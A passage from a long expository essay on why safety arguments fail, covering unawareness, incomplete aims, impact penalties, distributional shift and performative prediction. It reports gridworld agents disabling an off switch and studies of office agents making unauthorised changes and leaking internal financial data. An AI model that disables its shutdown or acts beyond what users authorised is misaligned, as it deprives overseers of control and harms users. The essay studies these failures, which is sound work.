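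The pump's designers could reduce the second term by fitting a reservoir too small to hold a fatal dose. If this cut the risk under a flawed argument from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁵, the total would fall to about 10⁻⁸. A second safety argument with its own 10⁻³ chance of a flaw would achieve the same, provided the flaws were independent. Their independence is doubtful, because some programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment made the same mistakes, and the Lean checkers shared a fault.

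Testing can help much more than its limited ability to prove reliability suggests. Suppose a flawed argument would mean a steady risk of 10⁻² a year, and hospitals use the pumps for a total of 1,000 years without an overdose. A flawed design would have only a 0.004% chance of such a record (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰), so the probability that the argument has this kind of flaw falls from 10⁻³ to about 4 × 10⁻⁸. The total risk is then about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹. Without the proof, the same record would be compatible with a risk of one in a thousand.

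This works only for flaws that would show up in ordinary use. An assumption that fails once a decade, or only when someone attacks the pump, could go unnoticed through a thousand years of clean records.

The formula is a basic law of probability, so any dispute has to be about the numbers. Fonseca and colleagues found at least one serious fault in or around each of the three systems they studied, so 10⁻³ would be optimistic for a claim that a new verified system will work as its users expect. It might be reasonable for a narrower claim about a well-tested component. The risk if the argument is flawed is easier to estimate for pumps than for an unprecedented experiment, because there are records of pumps without proofs.

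Anyone could use the formula to reject any safety argument by choosing large enough numbers, so people who use it should give evidence for their numbers. They should also apply it to the alternatives, since the case for keeping an old pump may be flawed too. Leaving out the second term assumes that it is zero, which is also a guess.

### Possibilities nobody has described

The event "not A" includes every flaw that anyone has missed. Some economists have asked whether ordinary probability can represent such possibilities at all. In "Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness" (1998), Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini considered models that begin with a list of all possible states of the world and represent each event as a set of states. They asked whether someone in such a model could be unaware of an event, meaning that it had never crossed their mind. They required three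 things:

- Someone unaware of an event doesn't know that it happened, and doesn't know that they don't know.
- Nobody can know that they are unaware of that particular event.
- Someone unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

The designers of the radar at Thule had not thought of echoes from the Moon. The third condition implies that they are also unaware of being unaware of lunar echoes. The first condition then implies that they don't know that they don't know that they are unaware of lunar echoes. But by the second condition, "the designers don't know that they are unaware of lunar echoes" is true in every possible state.

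So the designers don't know a statement that is true in every state. In these models, all statements that are true in every state are the same event, so the designers must also fail to know that it is either raining or not raining. If they do know that, they can't be unaware of anything. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini also showed that if people know whatever follows from what they know, then someone unaware of one event knows nothing.

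The theorem means that a single list of states cannot represent a sensible person who has overlooked something. Giving lunar echoes a probability of zero would not solve this, because that would describe someone who has considered the possibility and would bet against it at any odds, while the designers had not considered it until the echoes occurred.

But the theorem concerns unawareness of a particular event. The designers could still have known that they had probably missed something, and they could have described the possibility that their safety argument had a flaw without describing the flaw itself. So the theorem does not rule out giving "not A" a probability, but it does mean nobody can calculate that probability by listing every flaw and adding up the chances.

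In "'Reverse Bayesianism'" (2013), Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø argued that when people discover a new possibility, the old ones should keep their relative probabilities. They derived this rule from assumptions about how people's choices change as their awareness grows. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 60% chance that a faulty sensor caused a high drug reading and a 40% chance that a software error did. She then learns that a second medicine can block the drug's clearance, and gives this explanation a probability of 20%. The other two fall to 48% and 32%, which keeps their ratio at three to two.

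The rule is reasonable when the discovery has no bearing on the old possibilities, but it often has some. If the engineer learned that a nearby scanner can disturb sensors, she should consider a faulty sensor more likely relative to a software error than she did before. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue on similar grounds that the rule doesn't always hold. The rule also doesn't determine the 20%, and it applies only after the discovery, when the engineer already knows what she had missed. Karni and Vierø later extended their theory to people who expect to discover something they can't yet describe.

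Statisticians can sometimes estimate how often such surprises will occur. The Good–Turing method, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If a hospital has recorded 200 pump failures, and ten causes have each occurred only once, the chance that the next failure will have a new cause is about 10/200, or 5%.

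We can make this estimate without describing the new cause, but the failures have to keep coming from the same mixture of causes, which a software update or a new kind of patient could change. The method also estimates only how often new causes will appear. We can learn little from a log of 200 minor failures about whether the next new cause will trigger a false alarm or kill a patient, so we still need other evidence to estimate P(X|not A).

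## Specification failure: when the stated aim leaves something out

A hospital's log of pump failures contains only the events that someone decided to count as failures. If the designers aimed only to keep the drug level below 50 mg, a pump that does so has no logged failures, even if its alarm wakes every patient on the ward each hour. The designers may have predicted the noise correctly, but they left it out of the aim, so a better model would not have helped.

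### Two questions about a harm

Two questions help to locate the fault: whether a perfect model with the same aim would have prevented the harm, and whether a perfect aim with the same model would have done so.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that speeds through a puddle and soaks a pedestrian. Suppose the car's model predicts the splash, but the designers reward the car only for a short journey. The fault is then in the aim rather than the model. Predicting the splash more accurately would not change how the car drives, but penalizing it for splashing people would make it slow down.

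Self-driving cars in Boston stopped for seagulls standing in the road. The aim was good, since passengers want a car to avoid hitting things, but the model left out the fact that the birds would move if the car edged forward, which engineers later added.

A system can have both a faulty model and an incomplete aim. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and continued its round, smearing them through the house. Suppose it could not distinguish faeces from dust, and its only aim was to cover the whole floor. Even a perfect model would not have stopped it, because covering the floor would still have been its only aim. Perfecting the aim alone would not have helped either, because the robot would not have recognised the mess.

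Harm can also occur when the model and the aim are both good. If every road to the hospital is flooded, a car carrying an injured passenger may slow down, splash a pedestrian anyway, and still have done the right thing. The answer to both questions is no, as it was for the vacuum cleaner, so we also have to ask whether repairing both the model and the aim would have helped. Sometimes both answers are yes. If the car's map omits a faster, dry road, either correcting the map or adding a penalty for splashing would have kept the pedestrian dry.

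A specification failure is a fault in the stated aim. Rushby's unanticipated requirements fall into this category, and a proof cannot reveal them because it starts from the stated requirements.

### What the agent does not know

Saisubramanian and colleagues classify the side effects of agents, meaning systems that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal, by seven properties:

| Property | Range | Example |
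|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | Splashing a pedestrian; missing a construction worker's hand signals |
| Reversibility | Reversible or not | Marks on a wall; a broken vase |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or not | Puddles on one road; puddles on every road |
| Frequency | Common or rare | A robot that dirties rugs, in a house with many rugs or few |
| Stochasticity | Certain or a matter of chance | A robot that scratches the wall only on some of the occasions when it slips |
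| Observability | Full, partial or none | A scratch the robot's camera can or cannot see |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or does not | Seagulls that stop the car; a splash that does not |

The last property affects how soon people notice a problem. A car's makers learn quickly that it stops for seagulls, because it fails at its own task, but they may take longer to learn that it soaks pedestrians, because it still arrives on time.

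Saisubramanian and colleagues give three reasons why an agent may not know about its side effects. Side effects are hard to identify in advance, the agent may work in conditions unlike those it was trained in, and designers find some user preferences hard to write down. For instance, the makers of one robot vacuum cleaner learned only after selling it in Asia that it could catch the hair of someone lying on the floor.

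This classification is useful for choosing a remedy, but "incomplete knowledge" covers both not knowing what will happen and not knowing what people want. Saisubramanian and colleagues attribute the puddle case to the limited scope of the car's model, which does not represent splashing as undesirable. They also point out that a robot may observe a scratch it has made without having any information that scratches are bad. A complaint from the owner might provide that information, but a better camera would not.

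### How much an incomplete aim can cost

A better model can make a faulty aim more harmful, because it lets a system pursue that aim further. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when the harm has no limit. In their setting, people always want more of each of L attributes of the world, but limited resources prevent all of them from increasing together. People give a robot a proxy for what they value that covers only J of the L attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step, raising the proxy towards the highest level that resources allow.

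One of their examples is a system that recommends content. In a simpler version with two attributes, people value a company's advertising revenue, a, and the well-being of its users, w. Their utility, the total value they get, is U = 4a + w, and resources require that 2ᵃ + w ≤ 11. Each extra unit of revenue therefore costs twice as much well-being as the one before. The company tells the system to maximise revenue alone:

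| Revenue | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being | 10 | 9 | 7 | 3 | −5 | −21 | −1,013 |
| Utility | 10 | 13 | 15 | 15 | 11 | −1 | −973 |

People gain at first. The system continues long after the gains have turned into losses, because the losses are not in the proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if such a process settles, every attribute outside the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If any were higher, the robot could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. Utility can still end slightly higher than it started. If well-being cannot fall below −5, the system stops at a utility of 11.

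The main theorem gives two conditions under which utility falls to any chosen level u or below, whichever algorithm the robot uses. First, for every utility level, the set of possible states with at least that much utility must be compact, which here means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The example meets this condition because each additional unit of revenue reduces well-being by more than the last. If each unit always reduced well-being by two units, utility would rise by two per unit of revenue forever. Second, the floor under at least one attribute outside the proxy must be low enough for the chosen u.

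The compactness condition is fairly easy to meet, because diminishing returns are common. The condition on the floor is harder to meet, because many things people value can fall only so far, which limits the loss, though it may still be terrible. The theorem also assumes that the robot pushes the proxy to its maximum, whereas a weaker system might stop at two or three units of revenue. And it assumes that all the attributes compete for resources. If unhappy users leave the site, keeping them reasonably happy helps to maximise revenue. So the theorem shows that an incomplete aim can be ruinous, but not that most incomplete aims are.

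Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two remedies work. In one, the robot keeps every attribute outside the proxy at its starting value. If people set the proxy to their own utility with those attributes fixed at those values, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. But this remedy is demanding, because the robot has to hold constant many things that nobody has described to it.

The other remedy is for people to watch the robot and replace its proxy at regular intervals. Replacing the proxy does not by itself guarantee a better result than switching the robot off at once, because the robot might destroy much well-being for a tiny gain in revenue. The proof therefore assumes an efficient robot, which sacrifices other attributes only as much as raising the proxy requires. At each interval, people choose for the new proxy the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit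 of resources. In the example, revenue is the right choice up to about 2.5 units, after which the company should change the proxy or stop the robot. The robot must also change the world slowly compared with the time between interventions, and it must not prevent people from intervening.

This second remedy suits people who know what they value but cannot write it all down at once. It does not protect an attribute that nobody thinks to check.

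### Penalising change in general

Several researchers have tried to approximate the first remedy without listing everything that should stay constant. They subtract an impact penalty, a general measure of how much the agent changes the world, from its reward:

reward for the task − β · d(s; s′)

The penalty for side effects depends on the distance d between s, the state after the agent acts, and s′, a baseline state, and β sets its weight. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, contrast a robot that would break a vase by taking the shortest path with one that has to break eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by hitting the vase but not the reward for the omelette, so the designers don't have to mention vases.

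Their own measure, relative reachability, counts the options that an action closes off:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

|S| is the number of possible states, and the sum runs over all of them. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. It is 1 if the agent is already there, shrinks with the number of steps needed, and is 0 if x is out of reach. Suppose we ignore the number of steps, so that R is always 1 or 0, and the world has 100 states. From the baseline the agent could reach 80 of them, but after pushing a box into a corner it can reach only 50 of those 80. The penalty is 30/100 = 0.3. Pushing the box somewhere less awkward might rule out only five states, for a penalty of 0.05.

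Krakovna and colleagues tested several baselines for measuring side effects in gridworlds, simulated worlds of a few squares. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry person could eat it, because eating is irreversible. When the baseline was the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted, the agent rescued a vase from a belt, collected its reward and then put the vase back to be broken, because there was a penalty for leaving it intact.

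The baseline that worked best was the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. When the comparison also included the later consequences of acting and not acting, relative reachability performed well in the tests with the sushi, the vase and a box that the agent could trap in a corner. But the researchers chose the penalty's weight, β, by trying eight values and keeping the one that did best on a score hidden from the agent, and anyone who had such a score for the real world would have little need for the penalty.

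Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation, which measures changes in the agent's ability to pursue other aims. The agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where R(s, a) is the task reward for action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total future reward the agent could collect under a second aim, i, if it took action a and then pursued that aim as well as possible. Suppose there are two such aims, worth 10 and 6 if the agent does nothing. An action that reduces the first to 4 and leaves the second alone changes the total by 6 out of 16, or 0.375. With λ = 0.67, it costs the agent about 0.25.

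The extra aims can be random. Turner and colleagues generally used 30, but found that five were enough to protect the box. They think this works because damage tends to obstruct many aims at once, including the one the designers failed to state. The formula also penalises gains in ability, because an agent that disables its own off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any aim.

In five gridworlds, the full method avoided every side effect tested. A version of relative reachability failed in two. It disabled the off switch in one and put the vase back on the belt in the other. Turner and colleagues attributed these failures to its baseline and to the fact that it counted only losses. They expected it to pass all five if it used their design choices.

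These worlds had few states, and the exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of them. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a test suite based on the Game of Life, set a harder problem and cautioned that both penalties needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks, using a single extra aim that a neural network had derived from random exploration. Side effects fell to 28%, 39%, 63% and about 75% of those caused by an agent without the penalty. The penalized agent earned at least as much reward as the other agent on three of the tasks and less on the fourth. In a separate test on one task, a much heavier penalty made it stop moving.

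*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the system runs instead of fixing it beforehand, and derives guarantees about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This would remove much of the guesswork in choosing λ, provided someone can recognise the undesirable outcomes.

### Changes outside the model

Both penalties compare a description of the world after an action with a description of what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a robot's model covers only its own position, a box and a vase, and carrying the box across the room shakes a picture off the wall next door. The model's description of the world is the same whether or not the picture has fallen. Every R and Q calculated from that description is also the same, so the broken picture adds zero to either penalty. Raising β or λ doesn't help, because it just multiplies zero. Adding more random aims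 doesn't help either, because they all depend on the same description.

If the model includes the picture but not the effect of vibration on it, it still predicts a penalty of zero. An agent that learns from experience might correct this error, but only after breaking a picture.

The experiments largely avoided this problem. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing, and Turner and colleagues gave perfect models to the agents that planned ahead. An agent without a model to plan with failed the off-switch test. Turner and colleagues explain why using a single extra aim that gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, where each point counts for 0.4% less per step of delay. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 points, and waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch on the next step. The difference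 between these two is only 1, whereas the difference between disabling the switch and continuing to do nothing, and so being shut down, is about 250.

Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that these methods assume the agent's description of the world is sufficient to calculate the change. In the SafeLife study, Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's estimates may miss effects far from it. A heavy penalty might still prevent some harm that the model omits, since a robot that moves less shakes the walls less, but the route with the smallest predicted effect could also take the robot past the picture.

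Even with a perfect model, designers must still decide what "doing nothing" should mean. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving along a winding road. If it does nothing, the car crashes, so compared with that baseline, the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats.

### Office assistants that do too much

Language-model agents act through tools such as email and calendars, and people usually give them an aim of a sentence or two. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often such agents do more than the user asked, for example by commenting on a linked internal ticket when asked to reply to a customer about an outage. For each of 201 office tasks, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised, and a program compared that list with every change the agent made.

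Eleven models did each task once. They made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. A test that checked only the goal would have counted every run that achieved it as a success, even those with unauthorised changes. The rates ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although both achieved the goal in more than 85% of runs. Newer models existed when the paper appeared in October 2026.

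Many of the problems came from ambiguous requests, such as one to forward Alice's email when Alice had sent two with the same subject. The agents had instructions to ask in such cases, but in 38.8% of these runs they changed something before asking. On unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of the runs that achieved the goal still included an unauthorised change.

The rate was also higher for items connected to others. It was 22.1% when the item belonged to something larger, such as a series of meetings, and 21.0% when related records were in different tools, compared with 9.4% for isolated items. The agents could see all these records in advance, so missing data does not explain the failures. Some agents may have mispredicted what a tool would do, but many of the errors look like failures to work out what the user wanted, which makes them more like the puddle example than the seagull one.

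The definition of "authorised" is strict, and it does not measure harm. Three people who had not written the paper checked a sample of the changes. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the program on 72 of those, but they could not settle some others. Counting only changes visible outside the organisation lowers the overall rate to 7.6%.

Requiring agents to confirm before acting reduced unauthorised changes by 52–71% in three models, but it also lowered the rate at which they achieved the goal by 13–17 percentage points. Training may not be an easier solution. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) compared ways of training agents on examples of actions they must not take. None of the resulting agents learned to ask which contact the user meant when a new task left this unclear.

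*ClawsBench* (2026) found more serious errors in simulated workplaces. Agents forwarded internal financial information to outsiders and shared entire folders without checking what was in them. Some removed the budget figures from an email but still sent it to someone outside the company. These agents apparently treated the figures as sensitive without checking whether the recipient should get the email at all.

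*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) separates the aim from the surroundings more directly by adding hazards to the simulated world, such as instructions from someone other than the user, while keeping each task's instruction and correct end state the same. Across 16 models, the pass rate fell by 38.2 percentage points. Since the aim never changed, the hazards must account for the fall, although the study measured lost success rather than side effects.

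## Distributional shift: when the world stops matching the model

Distributional shift is a difference between the conditions under which a model was built or trained and those in which it is used. It can cause an AI agent to start failing even though its goal and program stay the same.

Suppose an app counts the cars on a road at seven in the morning, x, and forecasts how long the drive into town will take at eight, y. The data behind it have a distribution with two parts:

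P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

P(x) gives how often each number of cars occurs, and P(y | x) is the rule that links cars to travel times.

An input shift changes P(x), the distribution of inputs, but not P(y | x), the rule relating inputs to outcomes. For example, a festival may bring more cars than usual, but a given number of cars still causes the same delay. A rule shift changes P(y | x) for reasons unrelated to the model, such as roadworks that close a lane. An induced shift happens when people act on the model's predictions and so change the rule, and sometimes the inputs too. If drivers see a forecast of a long journey and stay at home, the journey takes less time than it would have without the forecast.

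Only an induced shift is a side effect of using the model. The festival and the roadworks would have happened without the app.

A shift in inputs does no harm if the model's rule is correct for every input, but often the rule is accurate only for the inputs in its data. Suppose the true travel time is 20 + 5n² minutes, where n is the number of cars in thousands, and every count so far has been between 1,000 and 2,000. A modeller who fits the straight line 10 + 15n to the data will be off by at most 1.25 minutes in that range. But with 3,000 cars, the line gives 55 minutes, while the drive takes 65.

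### Policies that change behaviour

The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), gave the classic statement of induced shift. Economists at the time compared policies by running large sets of equations that they had fitted to past data. Without the random shocks, the equations have the form

y(next) = F(y, x, a)

where y is the state of the economy, x is the policy together with other outside influences, and a is a list of fixed numbers that describe how people behave, such as how much of an extra dollar they spend. To compare two tax policies, an economist changed x and kept a the same.

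Lucas objected that the numbers in the list a come from people's decisions, which depend on what people expect the government to do. If λ describes the government's policy, the list is a function of that policy, a(λ), and a new policy changes both x and a. He accepted that a can also drift for outside reasons, such as new technology.

One of his examples is the Phillips curve, a supposed trade-off in which higher inflation brings lower unemployment and higher output. In his version, sellers see their own prices but not the general price level. A seller whose price rises unexpectedly can't tell whether people want more of that product or all prices have gone up, and so produces a little more. Across the economy,

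output above trend = k · (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose k is 0.5, and inflation has averaged 2% for so long that everyone expects 2%. Output is then 1% above trend in a year with 4% inflation and 1% below it in a year with none. An economist who plots these years sees a reliable line, which implies that permanent inflation of 6% would keep output 2% above trend. But once people expect 6%, output returns to trend.

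Even k depends on policy. Lucas showed that k is proportional to τ²/(σ² + τ²), where τ² measures how much prices vary between markets and σ² measures how unpredictable the general price level is. If the two are equal and a more erratic policy then triples σ², the fraction falls from one half to one quarter, so k falls to 0.25. Sellers who have often seen all prices jump together have less reason to think a higher price is specific to their own product.

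The standard method can also underestimate a policy's effect. Suppose a $100,000 machine wears out by 15% a year, a firm's cost of capital is 14%, and the government offers a 10% tax credit on new machines. Ignoring other taxes, owning a machine for a year costs the firm 1.14 times what it paid, minus the resale value. That is $29,000 if there is never a credit and $26,100 if there always is, so a permanent credit saves $2,900. Suppose instead that the government offers the credit every other year. In a credit year, the firm buys at $90,000 and can resell when new machines cost the full price, so its cost is $17,600. In the other years, its cost is $37,500. The difference is $19,900, almost seven times the effect of the permanent credit.

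Lucas used these rates to criticise estimates that treated every tax change as permanent. For a credit that is absent for five years on average and then present for one, the ratio is about 4.5. He warned that the ratio would probably be somewhat smaller if firms needed more than a year to adjust.

He concluded that such models cannot validly compare policies, however well they forecast. Forecasters kept their models accurate by re-estimating the equations and adjusting them after recent errors. This works for the next few quarters but does not show how people would respond to a new policy, which is a good reason not to treat a forecasting record as evidence about interventions. But the argument shows only that behaviour will change, not that the change will always be large. Keynesian economists questioned whether the argument explained the unemployment and inflation of the 1970s, and tried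 to test how much policy changes had altered behaviour.

Lucas's remedy was for governments to follow clear, announced rules, because economists can then study how behaviour has varied with such rules and estimate a(λ). He thought policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". The remedy is weakest for a new kind of policy, because there is no past behaviour under it to study.

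### Systems that adapt

Animals, microbes and software users also adapt to interventions. In *complex systems are hard to control*, Jacob Steinhardt argues that this makes complex adaptive systems hard to control. He defines these as systems with many interacting components that adapt to their environment and change together over time. When a city builds a highway to relieve congestion, for example, the extra capacity attracts new drivers. During parts of the COVID-19 pandemic, people became less cautious when cases fell and more cautious when they rose, which made many policies surprisingly ineffective.

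Steinhardt thinks engineers' usual methods do not solve this problem. Modularity, dividing a system into separate parts, is hard to maintain when the parts adapt to one another. Redundancy, which engineers value for its backups, makes an adaptive system harder to steer. When one street is blocked, for example, traffic moves to the next.

He applies the argument to deep learning, partly because people adapt to AI systems. Users try to get around a chatbot's safeguards, which pushes it into conditions unlike those it was trained on. If writing assistants make one style easier to write than others, that style may come to dominate what people write, and then the data that developers use to train the next assistants.

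A commenter objected that the thesis is partly circular, because people call a system complex when they find it hard to understand. This is a fair criticism of some uses of the word, but Steinhardt's definition mentions interaction and adaptation, not difficulty. The commenter's better objection was that most of the examples describe a single attempt at control. People who try repeatedly can use the result of each attempt to improve the next.

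The examples can't settle this because they are illustrations GPT-4 produced for the post, not a survey of attempts at control. The mathematics of repeated forecasting gives a clearer answer because it distinguishes cases where repeated attempts converge from those where they don't.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose predictions influence the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

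Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers in a model, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people use the model with those numbers. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that D(θ) can cover changes in the inputs as well as in the rule. A bank's applicants might, for instance, rearrange their finances to get a better score. Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is about a data point z. The modeller uses a model, collects the data that result, and picks the model that would have had the lowest average loss on them:

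θ(next) = the θ′ with the lowest average ℓ(z; θ′) over data from D(θ)

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if this retraining gives back the same model. They proved that repeated retraining closes in on a single stable model whenever

ε < γ/β

The symbols have the following meanings:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the model changes by one unit, the distribution moves by at most ε, measured by how far one would have to shift probability, on average, to turn the old distribution into the new one.
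- γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards as the model changes. A larger γ means a more sharply defined best model.
- β is the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change when either the model or the data change.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if εβ/γ is below 1.

In the simplest case, the app publishes a single travel-time forecast f each morning, and its loss is the squared error (y − f)². The slope of this loss is 2(f − y), which changes by 2 for each minute's change in f or y. So γ and β are both 2, and the limit γ/β is 1.

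Suppose a longer forecast keeps some drivers at home, so that a forecast of f minutes leads to a drive of 60 − 0.5f minutes. Here ε is 0.5. If the app forecasts 60 minutes on Monday, the drive takes 30. If the app then uses each day's actual time as the next day's forecast, the drive takes 45 minutes on Tuesday and 37.5 on Wednesday. The forecasts converge to 40 minutes, and a forecast of 40 is correct.

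If drivers react more strongly, the actual time might be 100 − 1.5f, which makes ε 1.5. A forecast of 40 is again correct, but the app will not reach it this way, because each error is 1.5 times the previous one. A forecast of 42 leads to a drive of 37 minutes, a forecast of 37 to one of 44.5, and a forecast of 44.5 to one of 33.25.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining can fail when ε is at or above the limit, not that it always does. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) likewise says only that the guarantee disappears if one of its conditions fails. In the second example, the app can succeed by moving only halfway from its last forecast to the latest travel time. A forecast of 42 then leads to 39.5 and next to about 40.1.

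This supports the commenter's point that people can learn from repeated attempts. But such learning requires that the forecaster can make several attempts without serious harm and that people keep responding in the same way. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same distribution, whenever it is used, but drivers who have noticed a week of bad forecasts may start to ignore the app. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that the distribution a model induces can be observed only after deployment, so even the first attempt has to take place in the world.

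Sometimes no forecast can be correct. If enough drivers avoid the road whenever the forecast is 45 minutes or more, the drive might take 30 minutes on those days and 60 on all others. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 30 and 60 forever. Perdomo and colleagues give an example of the same form, which is an exact version of Merton's self-defeating prediction.

Newer work avoids this problem by choosing between models at random. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) credits Farina and Perdomo with showing that a modeller can always find a nearly stable mixture of models efficiently, however the data change in response. It offers a method that needs exponentially fewer deployments, which is an advantage when each deployment is an experiment on the public.

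Stability does not guarantee accuracy, though. In the last example, the app could toss a coin each morning and publish a forecast of either 45 minutes or slightly less. The drive would average 45 minutes over many days, and no single fixed forecast would do noticeably better on the resulting data. The mixture is therefore nearly stable, but it is wrong by about 15 minutes every day.

Even a stable and accurate forecast can do harm. Suppose 5% of a group of borrowers would default at the ordinary interest rate, but the bank charges more when it forecasts more defaults, and each percentage point in its forecast thereby adds half a point to the actual default rate. A forecast of 10% is then stable and exactly right, because 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 10, but half of those defaults are a side effect of the forecast.

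### What the original data cannot show

The economist who fitted a Phillips curve to years when expected inflation stayed at 2% had left that variable out of the model, and the omission made no difference until the policy changed. The effect of an omitted variable can be hidden in the original data because the variable never changes there, or because it always moves in step with a variable in the model, whose estimated effect then includes the effect of the omitted one.

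D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied a related problem, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training method is underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. The usual tests give no reason to prefer one of these models over another, but the models may behave very differently after a shift.

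This can happen even when the equations have exactly the right form. One of their examples uses the simple epidemic model of susceptible, infected and recovered people, where b is the number of people one case would infect per day if everyone were susceptible, and d is the number of days a case is infectious. Early in the epidemic, cases grow at a rate of b − 1/d, and the early data show only that difference. The rate is 0.1 a day both when b = 0.2 and d = 10 and when b = 0.6 and d = 2.

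The two versions fit the first weeks equally well, but in the first about 15% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 1.5%. A lockdown that halves b would also have different effects: cases would stop growing in the first version and fall by almost a fifth every day in the second. More data from the same weeks would not help much, so epidemiologists use outside evidence, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus.

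D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in systems that had learned from real data. They trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random numbers that started the last stage of training. The models' performance varied more on photographs from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the models gave almost equally reliable probabilities for each of the four familiar camera types, but their reliability differed markedly on the fifth.

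They also built 1,000 formulas for predicting eye pressure from people's genes, using data from a mostly British population. All performed about equally well on other British people. Their accuracy varied much more on people from other backgrounds, and a formula's rank in the first group was only weakly correlated with its rank in the second (about 0.14).

In a third case, D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models on the hospital records of some 700,000 American veterans to predict acute kidney injury. Doctors often order extra blood tests, at unusual hours, for patients who worry them, so a model can use the time of a test as a proxy for risk. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests not directly related to kidney injury, the models did worse and their scores varied more from model to model. Rescheduling a hospital's ward rounds might therefore make some of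 these models less accurate but not others, even if patients' kidney health stayed the same. The researchers acknowledge that this experiment is imperfect, because kidney function itself varies during the day and the removed blood tests contain some medical information.

A model trained without the times did just as well on the ordinary test, so people could remove the dependence without losing accuracy. That isn't always possible. Doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a growth they suspect is cancerous, and one program for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink. The ink may reflect things the doctor knew that are not in the photograph, so any model that predicts the training data as well as possible has to use it. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure.

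Training several models and comparing them on unusual inputs can expose hidden dependence caused by underspecification, because their predictions differ. The comparison misses structural failures, where all the models make the same mistake. In either case, somebody has to think of the unusual inputs, such as a new camera or a rescheduled ward round.

These experiments used models from 2020 and earlier, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* warns about planning with accurate models, which suggests that the problem remains. Underspecification is also one reason an AI system's test results may not hold when the system is in use.

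### What monitoring can detect

If people can't foresee a shift, they may still be able to notice it. They can watch the inputs, which requires no knowledge of the outcomes, or compare forecasts with what happened. For the travel app, these methods have different blind spots:

| Change | Seen in the inputs? | Seen in the forecast errors? |
|---|---|---|
| A festival brings more cars than ever before | Yes | Yes, if the model's rule is wrong for so many cars |
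| Roadworks close a lane, with the usual number of cars at seven | No | Yes, after the drive |
| Drivers react to forecasts that have not settled | Only if the count at seven changes | Yes, but not the cause |
| Drivers react to forecasts that have settled and are correct | Only if the count at seven changes | No |
| Drivers avoid the main road by passing a school where nobody counts cars | No | Not if the forecasts for the main road stay correct |

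Comparing a model's forecasts with outcomes detects more than monitoring its inputs, but the outcomes may come late or never. A bank may wait years to learn whether a loan was a mistake, and it never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Doctors who respond to a correct warning about a patient's kidneys may prevent the injury, which makes the warning look like a false alarm.

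Forecast errors also don't show whether the forecasts caused them. Roadworks and nervous drivers can both make the app wrong by ten minutes. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses how to detect the drift that a model's own predictions cause in a stream of data. It also explains that a stable model is hard to detect because it appears optimal on the distribution it produces. The bank that forecasts 10% defaults and gets 10% would see no error, even though its forecast doubled the default rate.

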